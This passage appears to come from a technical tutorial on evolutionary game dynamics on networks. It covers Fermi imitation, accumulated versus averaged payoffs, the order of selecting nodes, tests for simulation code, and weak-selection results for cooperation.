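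Their estimate of the critical cost uses the same calculation as the 4/3 in the worked example. With T = 1.5 and no costs, a lone defector with the average number of links, 8, earns 8 × 1.5 = 12 among cooperators. Its neighbour is expected to have more links, about 18.4 in this network, because well-connected nodes appear in more neighbourhoods. All but one of those links lead to cooperators, so the neighbour earns 17.4. Dividing the payoff difference of 5.4 by the degree difference of 10.4 gives a critical cost of about 0.52. For T = 1.9, the same method gives 0.21. These estimates depend only on which payoff is larger, so they also indicate where a typical comparison changes direction under Fermi imitation.

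#### Results with the Fermi function

Roca and colleagues repeated their simulations with the Fermi function on Barabási–Albert networks of 10,000 nodes, with an average of eight neighbours per node. They simulated the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt at β = 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01. At β = 10 the results closely resembled those under the proportional rule, with a clear increase in cooperation in snowdrift games and a smaller effect in the other two. The network's influence faded as selection weakened at lower β.

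Roca and colleagues attribute the concentration on snowdrift games to the sign of S. When P = 0 and S > 0, a cooperating hub gains payoff on every link, even those to defectors, so each extra link raises its total. In the donation game, S = −c, so each defecting neighbour lowers a cooperating hub's payoff by c. This explanation depends on where zero lies on the payoff scale, because with a cost per link greater than S, the hub would lose payoff on its links to defectors.

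Antonioni and Tomassini also tested the same four values of β on artificial social networks, which have more clusters and communities than Barabási–Albert networks and fewer extreme hubs. Cooperation was slightly lower but otherwise followed the same pattern. Both sets of Fermi runs used only accumulated payoffs.

Maciejewski and colleagues compared accumulated and averaged payoffs under the Fermi rule, on grids of 50 by 50 nodes and on Barabási–Albert networks of 2,500 nodes, both with four neighbours on average. With accumulated payoffs, heterogeneity increased cooperation in all three games. With averaged payoffs, it helped much less, and where T was below 1 + S, it even reduced cooperation. The main finding of Szolnoki and colleagues therefore does not depend on proportional copying. Maciejewski and colleagues also showed analytically that averaging removes a star network's ability to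 support cooperation under weak selection.

More recent work has added other influences to the Fermi rule. Mittal and colleagues found that heterogeneity helps cooperation under pairwise comparison when nodes often change strategy for reasons outside the game. *Long-range social pressure and the evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks* compares the Fermi rule with earlier results for a proportional rule before studying social pressure. It uses scale-free and random networks with average degrees of 4 and 16 and keeps K at 0.1. With accumulated payoffs, raising the average degree from 4 to 16 makes typical totals about four times as large, so selection becomes stronger although K stays the same.

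### One β for every pair of nodes

The Fermi function does not divide the payoff difference by anything that grows with degree. Suppose the defector i's cooperating neighbour is a hub with 100 links, 60 of them to cooperators. The hub earns 60 × 3 − 100 = 80 and the defector earns 3 as before, a difference of 77. The table compares this pair with two poorly connected nodes whose totals differ by 1.

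| Selection strength | Totals differ by 1 | Defector and hub, totals differ by 77 | Defector and hub, averages differ by −0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.01 | 0.502 | 0.684 | 0.498 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.525 | 1.000 | 0.483 |
| β = 1 | 0.731 | 1.000 | 0.332 |
| β = 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

At β = 1, selection is moderate between the two small nodes, but between the defector and the hub the Fermi function is practically a step function. The hub would copy the defector with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻³⁴, so this would never happen in a simulation. Lowering the defector's probability of copying the hub to 0.731 would require β = 1/77, or about 0.013. Copying between the two small nodes would then be almost random, with a probability of 0.503.

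This saturation means that noise affects the network unevenly. Poorly connected nodes make frequent mistakes, while a hub with a large positive total makes none. Beyond a certain point, only the sign of the payoff difference matters. The proportional rule avoids this by dividing by the larger degree. It gives the defector a probability of 77/(4 × 100) ≈ 0.19 of copying the hub, almost the same as the 0.2 for copying j.

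The divisor can also make a cooperator less likely to defect when it has more defecting neighbours. Luthi and colleagues consider two cooperators with only defecting neighbours, one with three and the other with six. Each defector has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3T. If S is zero, the first cooperator copies a defector with probability 3T/(3M) and the second with probability 3T/(6M), so the second is half as likely to defect. Luthi and colleagues consider this unreasonable and propose a divisor based on the highest payoff the role model could earn and the lowest the focal node could earn. Under the Fermi rule, both cooperators defect with the same probability.

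Masuda expected link costs to have similar effects under other copying rules, provided that copying does not depend on payoffs in an extremely nonlinear way. Fermi imitation can be that nonlinear when one of the nodes is a hub. The payoff difference still changes sign at the same cost, but the copying probability changes abruptly there, whereas under the proportional rule it would change gradually. At K = 0.1, adding 0.01 to the payoff from every link multiplies the odds that a node with two links copies a hub with 100 by exp(9.8), or about 18,000.

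Averaging prevents saturation caused by degree, because averaged payoffs in the donation game always lie between −c and b. Two payoffs can therefore differ by at most b + c, which is 4 in the example, however large the hub. But *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks* notes that averaging can also reduce payoff differences between individuals, which weakens selection even when β is unchanged. A fair comparison of the two methods should therefore test each at several values of β, to check whether a loss of cooperation under averaging simply reflects weaker selection.

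On any network, and with either method of totalling payoffs, multiplying every payoff by a constant has the same effect as multiplying β by that constant. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) varies the payoff scale in a model of 100 players. Multiplying payoffs by 0.01 makes strategies spread almost as if by chance, while multiplying them by 10 makes unconditional defection take over with high probability. When payoffs are accumulated, a large degree acts like a large payoff scale, but only for the node that has it.

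### Deception on three networks

*Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (October 2026) shows how accumulated payoffs can complicate a comparison between networks. Its 900 agents deceive, tell the truth or investigate others' claims, and it examines how a small share of committed agents, who never change strategy, influence the rest. It uses Fermi imitation with K = 0.1 on a square lattice with four neighbours per node, a scale-free network with about four on average, and a complete graph, where everyone has 899.

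In the main setting, a deceiver gains 0.1 from a truth-teller and loses 0.15 to an investigator, and a truth-teller gains 0.25 from an investigator. The other player in each pair loses or gains the same amount, and two agents with the same strategy both get zero. If all three strategies are equally common, a truth-teller earns about 0.067 more per link than a deceiver.

On the lattice, this adds up to an expected difference of 0.27 over four links. Dividing by K gives an exponent of 2.7, so a deceiver copies a truth-teller with probability 0.935. On the complete graph, the total difference is 60 and the exponent is 600. With the same K, mistakes are therefore fairly common on the lattice and practically absent on the complete graph.

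Committed truth-tellers increase deception among the other agents most when they make up 13% of the lattice (85.1% deceivers), 30% of the complete graph (70.0%) or 2% of the scale-free network (88.8%). The study attributes these differences to topology, but part of the difference between the lattice and the complete graph could instead come from selection that is 225 times as strong per unit of average payoff.

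Because both of these networks are regular, one more run on the complete graph with K = 22.5 could separate the two explanations. Selection would then be as strong as on the lattice with K = 0.1. No single K can match the lattice's selection strength across the scale-free network, because the strength differs from node to node. A run with averaged payoffs and K = 0.025, which leaves the lattice results unchanged, would show how much of the sharp response at 2% depends on hubs' large totals.

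### Which method to use

Accumulated payoffs are appropriate if each link provides something that adds up, such as food, income or offspring. Luthi and colleagues argue that well-connected people may owe their contacts to social skill or opportunity, so there is no reason to remove their advantage. Maciejewski and colleagues also prefer accumulated payoffs for comparing different networks, because everyone then plays the same game.

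The main argument for averaging is that time is limited. Someone with many contacts is likely to meet each of them less often and must put effort into maintaining them, and an average roughly reflects both. Averages are also easier to compare with well-mixed theory, as Szolnoki and colleagues note. However, averaging implies inconsistent numbers of games. If both players had time for the same number of games, i would play half of them with j, but j would play only a fifth of them with i, which is impossible because every game between them counts for both.

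Maciejewski and colleagues calculated what happens if every node starts m games with randomly chosen neighbours. A node also plays in games that its neighbours start, so in a large random network it plays about m(1 + k_i/k̄) games, where k̄ is the average degree. With k̄ = 4, a node with two links plays 1.5m games and a hub with 100 links plays 26m, about 17 times as many. Under this assumption, totalling payoffs from one game per link overstates the hub's advantage, because the hub then plays 50 times as many games, while averaging payoffs removes the advantage.

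They also simulated a version in which each event is a game with probability ω and a revision otherwise, and a node that copies a neighbour starts again with a payoff of zero. Under the Fermi rule, scale-free networks supported more cooperation than lattices when games were rare. Cooperation peaked at ω of about 0.25 (three revisions per game) on scale-free networks and about 0.5 on lattices. When games far outnumbered revisions, the two networks gave almost the same results. On the lattice, some nodes by chance went longer without switching, built up large payoffs and then hardly ever switched. Saturation can therefore arise without hubs if payoffs accumulate over time.

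Averaging payoffs can be reasonable when people judge their success per encounter, even though it does not reflect how often anyone actually plays. Antonioni and Tomassini suspect that most real situations lie between the two extremes. A modeller without evidence for either can use the mixed payoff of Szolnoki and colleagues and report how the result changes with α.

A paper on a heterogeneous network should state whether payoffs are totals or averages and give all four payoffs as used in the simulation, including any cost per link. "A prisoner's dilemma with K = 0.1" is not enough information to reproduce a result. The paper should also report the degree distribution, β, and the typical size of βΔ for links between poorly connected nodes and for links to hubs. If the zero of the payoffs is arbitrary, repeating the runs with a constant added to all four payoffs will show whether the conclusion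 depends on the choice of zero. A paper that compares networks with different average degrees should say whether β is held fixed or scaled inversely with the average degree.

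## Choosing who revises and who is copied, and testing the code

A simulation also needs a procedure for picking the focal node and its role model. The standard procedure, which Maciejewski and colleagues use along with most other network models, repeats this step:

1. Draw a focal node i, with the same probability for every node.
2. Draw a role model j from i's k_i neighbours, again with equal probabilities.
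3. Calculate π_i and π_j from the current strategies.
4. Calculate the copying probability f = 1/(1 + exp(−β(π_j − π_i))).
5. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below f, give i the strategy of j. Otherwise leave i unchanged.

On a network of N nodes, one round is N steps. Each node gets one turn per round on average, but the draws are independent, so about 37% of the nodes get no turn in a given round and some get several.

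### The order of selection

In a single standard step, i copies j with probability f/(N k_i), since the chance of drawing i is 1/N and the chance of then drawing j is 1/k_i. Sood, Antal and Redner (2007), in *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks*, compare this procedure with two others in a model without payoffs. If the modeller draws the role model j first and then picks the focal node from j's neighbours, the probability becomes f/(N k_j). If the modeller draws a link and tosses a coin to decide which end is the focal node, the probability is f/(N k̄), where k̄ is the average degree.

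In the worked example, the defector i has two links and earns 3, and the cooperator j has five links and earns 7. The table gives the expected number of times per round that one copies the other at β = 1, if the average degree is 4.

| Drawn first | i copies j | j copies i | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal node | 0.491 | 0.0036 | 136 |
| Link | 0.246 | 0.0045 | 55 |
| Role model | 0.196 | 0.0090 | 22 |

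Drawing a link gives a ratio of exp(4) ≈ 55, which comes from the payoffs alone. Drawing the focal node first, the standard order, multiplies this ratio by k_j/k_i = 2.5, and drawing the role model first divides it by 2.5. The standard order therefore favours the better-connected node by as much as an extra payoff of ln(k_j/k_i)/β would. The order of drawing matters more as selection weakens. In the example, the equivalent extra payoff is 0.09 at β = 10, 0.92 at β = 1 and 92 at β = 0.01.

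When all nodes have the same degree, the three orders give identical probabilities. Surprisingly, Wu and Holme (2009) found a difference on regular lattices in *Effects of strategy-migration direction and noise in the evolutionary spatial prisoner's dilemma*. They used Fermi imitation on lattices of up to 40,000 nodes, with four, six or eight neighbours each. At K = 0.3, cooperators were more common and survived at a higher temptation to defect when the focal node was chosen first than when the role model was chosen first.

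The difference must come from the way Wu and Holme organised the turns. They went through the whole population in a random sequence, reshuffled after every sweep, instead of drawing nodes independently. Suppose a defector has four neighbours, two of them cooperators so successful that it would certainly copy either one. If the focal node comes first, the defector gets exactly one turn per sweep and picks a cooperator with probability 2/4 = 0.5. If the role model comes first, each cooperator gets one turn and picks the defector with probability 1/4, so the chance that at least one of them picks it is 1 − (3/4)² ≈ 0.44. Wu and Holme make the same argument with a small lattice in an appendix. With independent draws, the defector switches with probability 2/(4N) per step, whichever node comes first.

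### The influence of hubs at β = 0

At β = 0 every copying probability is 1/2, so only how pairs are drawn affects the outcome. In the closely related voter model, the focal node always copies the neighbour it draws. Under Fermi imitation at β = 0 it copies only half the time, so the process takes twice as long on average but gives the same takeover probabilities.

Hubs still have more influence than other nodes under the standard step. A hub is no more likely than any other node to be the focal node, but many nodes can draw it as their role model.

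To measure this influence, give every node m a weight w_m and add up the weights of all cooperators. Consider a link between a defector i and a cooperator j. If i copies j, the sum rises by w_i, and if j copies i, it falls by w_j. Under the standard step these events have probabilities 1/(2N k_i) and 1/(2N k_j), so the link changes the sum on average by

(w_i/k_i − w_j/k_j) / (2N)

This is zero for every link if each node's weight is its degree. The cooperators' total degree then stays constant on average, although it fluctuates in any single run. In *Conservation laws for the voter model in complex networks*, Suchecki, Eguíluz and San Miguel proved this for networks with any degree distribution.

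The same calculation gives the weights for the other two orders. If the role model is chosen first, k_i and k_j swap places and the average change is proportional to w_i/k_j − w_j/k_i, which is zero if each node's weight is 1/k. If the link is chosen first, copying is equally likely in both directions, so all nodes have equal weight and the number of cooperators stays constant on average.

Once the population is uniform, the weighted sum equals either zero or the total weight of all nodes. Since its average never changes, the probability that cooperators take over must equal their share of the total weight at the start. Under the standard step, a strategy that starts at node i alone takes over with probability

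φ_i = k_i / (k_1 + k_2 + … + k_N)

In the worked example, a strategy starting at j is 2.5 times as likely to take over as one starting at i.

The contrast is greatest on a star, a hub linked to N leaves. For stars, N counts only the leaves, so there are N + 1 nodes. The hub has degree N and each leaf has degree 1, so the degrees add up to 2N.

| Drawn first | Weight of a node | Takeover from the hub | Takeover from one leaf | Hub and leaf, N = 10 |
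|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal node | k | 1/2 | 1/(2N) | 0.500 and 0.050 |
| Link | 1 | 1/(N + 1) | 1/(N + 1) | 0.091 and 0.091 |
| Role model | 1/k | 1/(N² + 1) | N/(N² + 1) | 0.010 and 0.099 |

Castellano's *Effect of network topology on the ordering dynamics of voter models* explains this by how often each node is the focal node. With ten leaves, the hub is focal in one step out of 11 under the standard order, in half of all steps if a link is chosen first, and in ten steps out of 11 if the role model is chosen first. In the last case, the hub often copies its leaves but is rarely copied by them.

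Suchecki and colleagues showed the effect on Barabási–Albert networks of 1,000 nodes with eight neighbours on average. The better-connected half of the nodes started with one opinion and the rest with the other. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the share of nodes holding the better-connected half's opinion rose quickly under the standard order, but stayed at one half when a link was chosen first. On a very large network of this type, the better-connected half has about 73% of the total degree, so its opinion would win with probability about 0.73 under the standard order.

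At β = 0, a strategy that starts at a random node takes over with probability one divided by the number of nodes under every drawing order, so hub influence does not favour it. However, strategies that arise through copying errors may not start at random nodes. On the star with ten leaves, drawing the role model first puts ten out of 11 errors on the hub, where they are almost sure to disappear. Strategies that arise through these errors have an average takeover probability of 0.018, compared with 0.091 for a strategy that starts at a random node.

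Payoffs can also affect where copying errors occur. Maciejewski and colleagues consider a star on which everyone cooperates and payoffs are accumulated, so the hub earns far more than its leaves and hardly ever copies anyone. With 100 leaves and β = 0.1, fewer than one in a million copying errors occur at the hub.

The order of selection also affects how long a neutral run takes. Redner (2017), in *Dynamics of Voter Models on Simple and Complex Networks*, considers scale-free networks in which neighbours' degrees are uncorrelated. If γ is 2.5, the number of rounds until the population is uniform grows roughly as N^(2/3) under the standard order, but in proportion to N if the role model is chosen first. A network 1,000 times as large then needs about 100 times as many rounds under the standard order and 1,000 times as many with the role model first.

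Antal, Redner and Sood, in *Evolutionary dynamics on degree-heterogeneous graphs*, studied a type with a small, fixed fitness advantage that starts at a single node. They found that its probability of taking over is proportional to the node's degree k if the focal node is chosen first, and to 1/k if the role model is chosen first. In a game, the advantage depends on who the neighbours are, so these formulas apply exactly only at β = 0.

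### Node-based and link-based selection when links change

Takesue (2017), in *Effects of updating rules on the coevolving prisoner's dilemma*, compared all three orders with the Fermi function and accumulated payoffs. The simulations used 1,000 nodes, each starting with eight neighbours, and payoffs R = 1, P = S = 0 and T = b. Each step either revised a strategy or, with probability w, drew a random link for possible rewiring. If that link joined two defectors, one of them dropped the other and linked to a random node instead.

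At β = 1 and w = 0.5, cooperators withstood the highest temptation when the focal node was chosen first and the lowest when the role model was chosen first. Link-based selection gave results in between. At b = 1.3, for instance, cooperators took over completely when the focal node was chosen first, as is standard, while defectors dominated when the role model was chosen first.

Takesue attributes this ranking to the rewiring. Defectors drop their links to one another, so cooperators end up with more links on average, and a randomly drawn neighbour is more likely to be a cooperator. Under the standard order, that neighbour is the role model, which helps cooperation spread. If the role model is drawn first, the neighbour is the node that may switch, so cooperators have more chances to become defectors.

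The results at β = 0, where payoffs have no influence, support this explanation. A little rewiring was enough for full cooperation under the standard order, but it suppressed cooperation when the role model was chosen first. Link-based selection favoured neither strategy. This agrees with the derivation above, in which link-based selection gives every node the same weight however the links change.

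The effect of selection strength also depended on the order of choosing. At b = 1.3, cooperators did worst at intermediate β under the standard and link-based orders, because weak selection preserved their advantage in being drawn and strong selection favoured their larger total payoffs. When the role model was chosen first, only strong selection helped cooperators.

Takesue's results do not show how large the difference would be on a fixed network, because strategies do not change anyone's degree there. At β = 0, a fixed network with randomly placed strategies favours neither strategy under any of the three orders. Wu and Holme expected that, with selection, unequal degrees would make the difference larger than on their lattices.

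### Comparing with the average neighbour

A focal node can also compare its payoff with those of all its neighbours at once. Nagashima and Tanimoto (2019), in *A stochastic Pairwise Fermi rule modified by utilizing the average in payoff*, used the average payoff difference across all neighbours instead of the difference from a single neighbour. This markedly increased cooperation in spatial prisoner's dilemmas.

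Suppose i's second neighbour in the worked example, a defector, earns nothing. The two neighbours then earn 3.5 on average, 0.5 more than i, so the Fermi function at β = 1 gives 0.622. A comparison with j alone gives 0.982.

When degrees differ, averaging the neighbours' payoffs affects hubs most. It changes nothing for a leaf, which has only one neighbour, but in a hub with 100 links, one neighbour with a high payoff hardly affects the average. The average also mixes the payoffs of cooperators and defectors, so it does not show which strategy did better. The model must therefore specify separately whose strategy the focal node adopts. If the node copies a randomly drawn neighbour, the takeover probabilities at β = 0 are the same as under the standard step.

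### Updating in turn or all at once

In many simulations, all nodes revise simultaneously. Every node draws a role model and compares payoffs from the same round, and all new strategies take effect together. *Coevolution of strategies and update rules in the Prisoner's Dilemma game* (2010) describes this as the common choice, and *Long-range social pressure and the evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks* still uses it with the Fermi rule.

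Under deterministic rules, whether players update together or in turn can change the outcome completely. Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, repeated an experiment by Nowak and May on a grid of 99 by 99 players who copied the most successful player in their neighbourhood. Cooperation persisted when everyone updated together but disappeared when players updated in turn. Antonioni and Tomassini found the opposite effect on scale-free and social networks, where updating in turn increased cooperation when nodes copied the highest earner.

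Under the Fermi rule the difference is usually small. Antonioni and Tomassini found very similar results with both methods on their social networks, at β from 0.01 to 10. *Coevolution of synchronization and cooperation in costly networked interactions* (2016) reports almost unchanged levels of cooperation on three types of network. Roca and colleagues found nearly identical results under the proportional rule. This is probably because random copying already breaks up the simultaneous moves that some patterns under deterministic rules depend on.

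But these simulations measured the level of cooperation in large populations. In a small population under weak selection, the timing of revisions can considerably change the probability of a takeover. In the well-mixed prisoner's dilemma with 20 players, ten cooperators and β = 0.01, cooperators take over with probability 0.109 if players revise one at a time, but only about 0.055 if all 20 revise at once. When all revise at once, each player can switch at most once per round, which reduces the variance of random fluctuations by about a quarter but leaves the average push towards defection unchanged. This has the same effect as raising β from 0.01 to about 0.0135.

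At β = 0, payoffs do not affect copying, so there is no selection to strengthen. With the standard choice of role models, the takeover probability remains proportional to degree even if all nodes update at once. Drawing role models first is harder to combine with simultaneous updating, because several role models may pick the same focal node. The modeller then needs a rule for which one that node compares itself with.

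### Tests with known answers

*Other ways of computing payoffs and other decision rules* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, 2024), a chapter of an online textbook, provides working code for the Fermi rule on networks. Users can choose total or average payoffs. All nodes update at once by default, but in one exercise readers change the code so that nodes update in turn. Payoffs must then be recalculated each time a node switches strategy.

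Four tests catch most errors in such a program. They need little computing time because the correct answers are known in advance.

#### A complete graph

On a complete graph every node is linked to every other, so the program must reproduce the well-mixed result. With 20 nodes, payoffs R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2, accumulated payoffs, β = 0.01 and ten cooperators at the start, cooperators should take over in 10.9% of runs. If the program gives a wrong value, it is often possible to tell from that value what the error is.

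| Result | Likely error |
|---|---|
| 0.891 | The payoff difference has the wrong sign |
| 0.500 | The payoffs do not reach the Fermi function |
| 0.472 | The program averages payoffs instead of adding them up |
| 0.119 | Each node also plays against itself |
| 0.055 | All nodes update at once |
| 0.000 | The program treats 0.01 as the noise K, which makes β = 100 |
| Runs never end | Nodes respond to their own gain from switching and copy nobody |

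With 10,000 runs, the standard error is about 0.003. Reliably distinguishing 0.109 from the 0.119 that self-play gives takes closer to 100,000 runs. If the result matches none of these values, outdated payoffs are a likely cause. Recalculating every payoff after each switch and comparing it with the stored value will reveal any that are outdated.

This test cannot detect a wrong order of selection, because all nodes of a complete graph have the same degree.

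#### A star at β = 0

On a star with N leaves, a strategy that starts at the hub must take over in half of all runs, and one that starts at a leaf must take over in 1/(2N) of them. With ten leaves, the correct values are 0.5 and 0.05. If the program gives 0.010 for the hub and 0.099 for a leaf, it is drawing the role model before the node that revises.

A value of 0.091 for both means that the program either draws links or ignores the network and picks role models from the whole population. Recording who copies whom shows which. Leaves have no links to one another, so if one leaf copies another, the program is ignoring the network. The star test does not check the payoffs.

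#### A constant added to all payoffs

On a regular network, adding the same constant to R, S, T and P must not change the simulation's results. The strictest test is to run the code with and without the constant, using the same sequence of random numbers, and check that every node makes the same choice at every step. Rounding can make the choices differ, so the payoffs should be numbers that a computer stores exactly. Izquierdo and colleagues use 1.1875 instead of 1.2 and −0.1875 instead of −0.2. A suitable constant is 0.25.

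If the two runs differ, the network may not be regular. The grid in the textbook's network code does not join opposite edges, so its corner nodes have two neighbours and the other nodes on its border have three. A constant added to every payoff then no longer cancels out of the differences in accumulated payoff. Code that generates random regular networks can also leave a few nodes with too few links. Printing the smallest and largest degree shows whether the network is regular.

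If all degrees are equal, the program may be comparing ratios of payoffs instead of differences. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008) notes that on regular networks, adding a constant to the payoffs affects the Moran rule, which depends on relative payoffs, but not the Fermi rule. Or some nodes may still have their initial payoff of zero because the program has not yet calculated their games.

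#### Totals and averages

On a regular network of degree k, accumulated payoffs at β must match averaged payoffs at kβ. For example, if k = 4, totals at β = 0.5 must match averages at β = 2. If k is a power of two and the payoffs are exact, the runs should again agree step by step.

A mismatch usually means that the program divides by the wrong number or divides only one of the two payoffs. For example, it may divide by k + 1 because its list of neighbours includes the node itself. In a program that uses K, averaging payoffs requires dividing K by k to keep selection equally strong. Multiplying K by k instead makes selection k² times too weak, or 16 times on a lattice where each node has four neighbours.

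The test also helps when comparing programs. In the same textbook's chapter on grids, *Other types of neighborhoods and other decision rules*, the Fermi rule always uses average payoffs. On a grid with eight neighbours per node and opposite edges joined, the grid program's selection parameter must be eight times that of a network program that sums payoffs for the two to match.

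## Predicting the population's course from the local rule

In a well-mixed population, the number of cooperators determines the chances of gaining and losing one. On a network, these chances can also depend heavily on where the cooperators are. For example, a ring of 12 nodes, each linked to the node on either side, can have six cooperators in one block or alternating with six defectors. In the block, only two links join a cooperator to a defector. With b = 3, c = 1 and accumulated payoffs, the cooperator at each of these links earns 1 in total and the defector earns 3. When cooperators and defectors alternate, all 12 links join a cooperator to a defector, and every cooperator earns −2 while every defector earns 6.

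| Six cooperators on the ring, β = 0.1 | Chance of one more | Chance of one fewer | Ratio of fewer to more |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one block | 0.038 | 0.046 | 1.22 |
| Alternating with defectors | 0.155 | 0.345 | 2.23 |

On a network, the state of the population is the strategy of every node. This ring has 2¹² = 4,096 possible states, and a network of 100 nodes has about 10³⁰. A computer can solve the equations for the ring, but not for a general network of 100 nodes. In the well-mixed theory, the chances that a strategy gains or loses a node have the ratio exp(−βΔ). This also fails in general on a network, because each chance is a sum over links between nodes with different strategies, and the payoff difference can vary from link to link. Theorists get around these problems by assuming weak selection, choosing very symmetrical networks, approximating the neighbourhoods or measuring the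 direction of change in simulations.

### The expected change under weak selection

Without selection, the cooperators' total degree, W, stays constant on average under the standard order of drawing, so W is the right quantity to follow when selection is added.

Take a mixed link between a defector i and a cooperator j, and let Δ = π_j − π_i. In one step, i copies j with probability f(Δ)/(N k_i), which raises W by k_i. With probability f(−Δ)/(N k_j), j copies i, which lowers W by k_j. The degrees cancel, so the link changes W on average by (f(Δ) − f(−Δ))/N. Adding up all mixed links gives

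expected change in W = (1/N) × Σ tanh(β(π_j − π_i)/2)

This is exact for any network and any β. When β is small, tanh(βΔ/2) is close to βΔ/2, so the sum becomes a sum of payoff differences.

The sum can also run over cooperators. For each cooperator j, add up the differences between its payoff and those of all its neighbours. A link between two cooperators then appears twice with opposite signs and drops out, which leaves only the mixed links:

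expected change in W ≈ (β/2N) × Σ k_j (π_j − mean payoff of j's neighbours)

Selection thus raises W when cooperators, weighted by degree, earn more on average than their own neighbours. Their payoffs relative to defectors elsewhere in the network don't matter.

In the donation game this is a serious obstacle, because the nodes a cooperator helps are its own neighbours. By donating, j lowers its own payoff by c k_j and raises the mean payoff of its neighbours by b, and both effects lower its payoff relative to theirs. A donation can help cooperation only if the recipient also cooperates, because the recipient then does better against its own neighbours. In the sum over mixed links, a donation to a cooperator adds b for each defector next to that cooperator, and a donation to a defector subtracts b for each cooperator next to that defector, including the donor.

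W ends at the total degree of the network if cooperators take over and at zero if they die out. The probability that they take over is therefore their starting share of the total degree, plus the expected changes in W, summed over the whole history and divided by the total degree. Under weak selection, these changes can be averaged over histories without selection. The remaining step is to find how likely two given nodes are to share a strategy when copying ignores payoffs.

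### A ring, at any selection strength

On a ring, no approximation is needed if a strategy starts at a single node, because its holders always form one block. With accumulated payoffs, a cooperator at the edge of its block and the defector next to it each have one cooperating neighbour, so the cooperator gets b − 2c and the defector gets b. The cooperator's payoff minus the defector's is therefore −2c, however large b is. When either strategy has only one holder, the difference falls to −(b + 2c).

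Clustering therefore protects cooperators on the ring only by letting them receive as much as the defectors they compete with. At every stage and for every positive β, the block of cooperators is still more likely to shrink than to grow.

Let φ_C be the probability that a single cooperator at a random node takes over a population of defectors, and φ_D the probability that a single defector takes over a population of cooperators. The ratio φ_C/φ_D is the product of all the ratios of up-steps to down-steps along the way. With averaged payoffs, this product is

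φ_C/φ_D = exp(−β(b + c(N − 1)))

The well-mixed population with averaged payoffs has exactly the same ratio. With 12 players, b = 3, c = 1 and β = 0.1, the ratio is exp(−1.4) ≈ 0.25 in both.

The death-birth rule, under which a node ignores its own payoff and its neighbours compete to be copied, gives a different answer. If a defector at the edge of its block revises, the competitors are a cooperator with payoff b − 2c and a defector with payoff 0. If a cooperator at the edge revises, they are a cooperator with 2b − 2c and a defector with b. As long as the blocks are not tiny, the cooperator's payoff minus the defector's is b − 2c in both cases, so cooperation can spread when b is more than twice c. The competitors are two steps apart, so a cooperator no longer competes directly with a node it helps.

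### Large regular networks

*The replicator equation on graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2006) extended this reasoning to large regular networks. Without selection, copying soon makes neighbours more likely to share a strategy. On a large random network where every node has k neighbours, the proportion of neighbours who cooperate is higher for cooperators than for defectors, by 1/(k − 1) on average.

At a mixed link, each end has k − 1 other neighbours. On average, the cooperator has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector has, but the defector also has the cooperator on this link as a neighbour. The two nodes therefore receive the same number of donations on average, and the expected payoff difference is −ck, which again does not depend on b.

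For other games, Ohtsuki and Nowak found that the share of cooperators follows a replicator equation with altered payoffs. Under pairwise comparison, S becomes S + H and T becomes T − H, where

H = (R + S − T − P)/(k − 2)

In the donation game, H is −2c/(k − 2), which makes defection more attractive. In the stag hunt with R = 4, S = 1, T = 3 and P = 2, H is zero, so the network does not move the break-even point. If S is 0 instead, H is −1/2 for k = 4, and the share of cooperators needed to break even rises from 2/3 to 5/6. The correction always favours the strategy that does better when both are equally common. It disappears as k grows and the network becomes more like a well-mixed population.

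This theory requires weak selection, more than two neighbours per node and a very large network with few short loops. Its equation describes average shares, so it can't show which nodes matter most.

### Tracing strategies back with random walks

To predict a population's course on a finite network of any shape, we also need to know how often two nodes share a strategy. Allen and colleagues showed how to calculate this by tracing strategies back in time. Their paper, *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2017), deals mainly with death-birth updating.

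Node i's strategy can be traced back to the neighbour it was copied from, then to the neighbour that one copied, and so on. The trace moves from node to node like a random walker. A second walker starts at node j and traces the source of j's strategy. If the two walkers meet, they move together from then on, and i and j have the same strategy because it came from the same node. The sooner the walkers are expected to meet, the more likely the two nodes are to have the same strategy.

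Let τ_ij be the expected meeting time of walkers that start at i and j. It is zero if i and j are the same node. Otherwise, one of the walkers, each with probability 1/2, moves to a random neighbour, so

τ_ij = 1 + ½ × (mean of τ_mj over i's neighbours m) + ½ × (mean of τ_im over j's neighbours m)

These are linear equations, one for each pair of nodes. A network of 100 nodes has 4,950 pairs, far fewer than its 10³⁰ states.

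McAvoy, Allen and Nowak (2020), in *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies*, derived the condition for pairwise comparison itself, including the Fermi function. Selection favours cooperation, in the sense that φ_C exceeds φ_D, if a cooperator chosen in proportion to its degree is expected to earn more than a random neighbour of that cooperator. This is the sum derived above, averaged over the histories without selection. For the donation game with accumulated payoffs, their condition is equivalent to

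b(B − A) > cA

Here A is the sum of (k_i + k_j)τ_ij over all links. To get B, we sum τ over all pairs of each node's neighbours, add these sums across all nodes, and double the total. If B is larger than A, cooperation needs a benefit-to-cost ratio above A/(B − A). Otherwise, no ratio is high enough.

On a regular network the result is remarkably simple. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, give the mean meeting time as N − 1 across a link and N − 2 between the two ends of a random two-step walk. The second figure is lower because some two-step walks return to where they started. Inserting both turns the condition into

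−b − c(N − 1) > 0

The left side is the total payoff difference between a cooperator and a defector in a well-mixed population of N players. Under weak selection, a regular network of any degree or shape therefore has no effect on which strategy selection favours. When b and c are positive, selection always favours defection. McAvoy and colleagues' general proof also covers cooperators who pay a fixed cost or divide a fixed benefit among their neighbours.

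Under death-birth updating, by contrast, regular networks can favour cooperation. Zhang and colleagues' formulas give a critical b/c ratio of (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), which approaches k in large networks. Networks of 100 nodes with four neighbours each favour cooperation when b/c exceeds 4.26. The well-known rule that cooperation spreads when b/c exceeds the number of neighbours applies to death-birth updating, not to Fermi imitation.

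#### Heterogeneous networks

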